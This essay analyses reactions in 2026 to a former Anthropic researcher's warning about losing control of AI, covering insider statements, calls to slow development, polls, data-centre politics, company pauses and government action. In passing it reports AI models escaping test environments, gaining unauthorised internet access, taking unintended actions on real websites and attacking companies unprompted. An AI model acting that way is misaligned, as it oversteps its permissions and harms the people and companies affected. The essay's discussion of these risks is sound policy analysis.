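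Two better-known researchers supported the warning within days. Paul Christiano, another of the six from 2016, was joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. He saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). He also said that OpenAI was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level (AInauten, *OpenAI not on track to reduce risk of ‘catastrophic’ loss of control*). Hinton told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction (Zeteo, 2026, *The AI Apocalypse?*).

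Hubinger's 10% is a personal guess about something that has never happened, and running an alignment team doesn't make someone good at forecasting it. The median superforecaster in the 2022 study put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Hubinger's admission about Anthropic's plan for aligning superintelligence is much stronger evidence than his estimate, because he is in a very good position to know whether his own company has such a plan.

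Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had offered no documents, no examples of negligence and no legislation, so the public and regulators had little to act on. This was largely fair, though Coxon did have some ideas about remedies. Hajdari (2026), in *'A gamble with our lives'*, reports that he thought the summer's incidents had made agreements between American companies more viable, and that preventing a global race might take "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

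The thread drew more than 100 million views within days anyway, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 about one million. These figures don't count distinct people, and many of those counted probably scrolled past. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. That week the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked countries for "cast-iron guarantees" of safety (Fortune, 2026), but nobody knows how to give them.

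### Company leaders call for a slowdown, and two governments object

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay whose central sentence was "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about that summer, and argued that an extra year or two, if people used it for alignment research, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thus treated the missing technical solution as a reason to slow development. His argument works only if another year of research would bring useful results, which most of his fellow signatories presumably believe but cannot prove.

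Anthropic committed to the first part of the essay's three-part plan, whatever its rivals did. It promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems so that they could check its safety measures, report incidents and assess models during training. The public could learn a great deal from this about what goes on inside the company, but the commitment does not slow AI development.

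Elon Musk said that Amodei was right, and Sam Altman also supported a slowdown, but President Donald Trump did not. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, Trump said that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger to the world, and China's foreign ministry objected to this description. A ministry spokesman said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The reply left open whether Beijing considered the technology dangerous.

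Money is another obstacle to a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI. The comparison to a prisoner's dilemma is only partly right, because whether it fits depends on what a company would do if it were sure its rivals would slow down.

In an invented example, two companies each decide whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 1, and a company that slows down alone gets 0. If racing alone is worth 4 points, each company does better by racing whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which only enforcement can end. But if racing alone is worth only 2, because the racer may lose control of its own system, each company would rather slow down if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the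 same.

The employees who signed in July describe the situation with the 2, where good inspection might be enough because each side could see what the other was doing. Trump's remark sounds more like the situation with the 4, because he wants to stay ahead, not just avoid falling behind. If both are sincere, better inspection tools would help with the companies but not with the White House.

### Polls and the midterm elections

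CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported on 18 September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This is close to the central fear of losing control of AI, which few polls measure so directly. Respondents wanted to slow development but not stop it.

In an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults conducted between 24 and 28 September, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans), while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control (Fortune, 2026, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*).

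The second result is easy to overinterpret, because respondents can call something very important without giving anything up. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. "Human control" can also mean several things. A truck driver interviewed for the Fortune story mentioned *The Terminator*, but his main concern was self-driving trucks taking his job.

Coxon's thread can't explain much of the public concern about AI either. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of Americans polled by Quinnipiac in March 2026 thought AI would do them more harm than good in daily life, a larger share than a year earlier. An August survey in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 59% wanted strict regulation because of the risks, while 25% wanted little regulation in order to promote innovation.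 The share who said they were angry about AI had risen from 19% to 30% since late 2024. Measuring the thread's effect would require polls that asked the same question shortly before and shortly after 8 September.

AI was an issue in the midterm campaigns mainly because of data centres, which were prominent in major races. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% said building them rapidly was not a good thing and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved over the summer to pause or restrict construction. Local opposition had already blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter.

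A voter who opposes a data centre because of her electricity bill may slow AI down slightly without thinking about extinction. Her county can refuse a building permit, but it cannot require that a model be aligned. In John Kingdon's terms, the opponents of data centres had a problem, a ready measure and politicians with a motive. People worried about loss of control had a problem and, by September, the support of some politicians, but no ready measure. It was less clear which party would gain from the subject. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

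### What companies and governments did

OpenAI's pauses are the clearest change in behaviour, since no company had paused after the 2023 letter. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access.

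OpenAI could decide when to end the second pause because it had a specific cause that engineers could deal with. A pause until alignment is solved would have no end that a company could decide on in this way. These few weeks therefore show that a frontier company will stop work, even at a disadvantage to itself, when something specific has gone wrong, but they are weak evidence that it would stop because of a danger that nobody can yet measure.

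Anthropic's record is mixed. In February it abandoned a unilateral commitment in its safety policy, according to The Next Web. In October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, as it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). In November it sold shares to the public and released Claude Fable 5.2. By then, Amodei's call for a slowdown had produced no visible slowdown at his own company, though carrying on is not quite hypocrisy because he had asked the whole industry to slow down.

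The US government refused to slow AI down in general but was willing to stop particular models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI later limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

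Lawfare's analysis therefore calls the framework a licensing system in practice. Outsiders can't easily judge how well it works. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without published criteria, a company doesn't know what it must show, and the public can't tell whether officials are testing for loss of control, help with hacking, or something else.

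In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. It would permanently ban the development of superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, and pause other advanced AI development until a new regulator set safety rules. Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan introduced a milder bill, which would have a federal standards agency monitor how AI systems are used in AI research. Neither bill has passed, so they are evidence only of their sponsors' views.

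Since August 2026, EU law has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December over the summer's escapes from test environments, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on 4 December. The Next Web reported in October, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, that some lawyers consider such testing exempt from the law because it is research.

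*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (Qiushi, November 2026), an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Two months earlier, Beijing had dismissed Amodei's warning as fearmongering. The two positions are compatible, since a government can fear the technology and also suspect an American company of using that fear against it. The essay does not commit China to anything, but it weakens the argument that Chinese leaders would never discuss limits because they see no danger.

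### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Critics say that frontier AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful and to encourage rules that only large firms can afford. A company that expects to sell shares has some reason to describe its product as the most powerful technology in history. An executive's warning is not evidence of danger if she would issue it whether or not she believed it.

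This theory fits Coxon poorly. He left two months before any of his shares vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. The researchers who backed him while still working at Anthropic did have something to gain, but it is hard to see how admitting that their company had no plan would attract investors. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Amodei has answered the charge about rules by saying that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies.

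Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its head asked to regulate the pace. Even an honest leader in that position could easily confuse the public interest with keeping the lead. This is a good reason to have somebody else set the rules, and Coxon, who thought private companies should not decide alone, would probably agree.

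Insiders can also be sincere and wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Working long hours among colleagues who share a fear may lead people to overestimate the danger.

The most substantial disagreement is about the pace of change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defence of the status quo. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results can be checked and its performance on open-ended tasks. They also expect people and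 organisations to adapt slowly, which would limit how fast AI changes the world.

The chasm would slow the intelligence explosion that Coxon fears if AI research depends heavily on open-ended judgement, such as choosing which question to ask, but it would matter much less if most of the research consists of running experiments with a score. As thezvi argued in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, sincere disagreements about AI policy usually stem from different expectations about the speed of progress. Kapoor and his colleagues nevertheless want institutional reforms, which governments could begin without waiting for a solution to alignment.

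### Incidents, faster progress or insiders?

Insiders' testimony alone can't explain why so many people paid attention in September 2026. Hinton left Google in 2023, Leike left OpenAI in 2024 and Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, all with similar warnings, but none reached an audience close to the size of Coxon's. Between Sharma's letter and Coxon's thread, AI agents broke into real companies, progress sped up, and opposition to data centres became a majority view. Hubinger and other serving employees also publicly agreed with Coxon within a day of the thread. Because so much changed in seven months, the comparison can't show which factor mattered most.

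Public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March, before the break-ins, so the break-ins did not create the public's distrust. But they gave people a concrete example of the danger. Someone who cannot assess an argument about superintelligence can still understand that a program attacked another company without being told to. Among insiders, faster progress seems to have mattered more. *Pacing the Frontier* is about automated research, and several signatories wrote in their comments that the speed had shocked them. Amodei had written in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

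Luck may explain much of the difference in reach. Lichtenberg describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more people repeat it. A post can set one off if a few large accounts happen to share it early, while an equally good post gets little attention. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 100 million views are no evidence about the size of the danger.

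The lack of a solution did not stop people from taking the risk seriously. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan helped make the story alarming, and by November more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Anthony Downs would have predicted that public interest would fade once people learned how much they would have to give up for a remedy. AP-NORC finished its interviews less than three weeks after Coxon's thread, which was too soon to show whether that would happen. Repeating the questions in 2027, and adding one about how much people would give up for slower progress, would test his prediction better.
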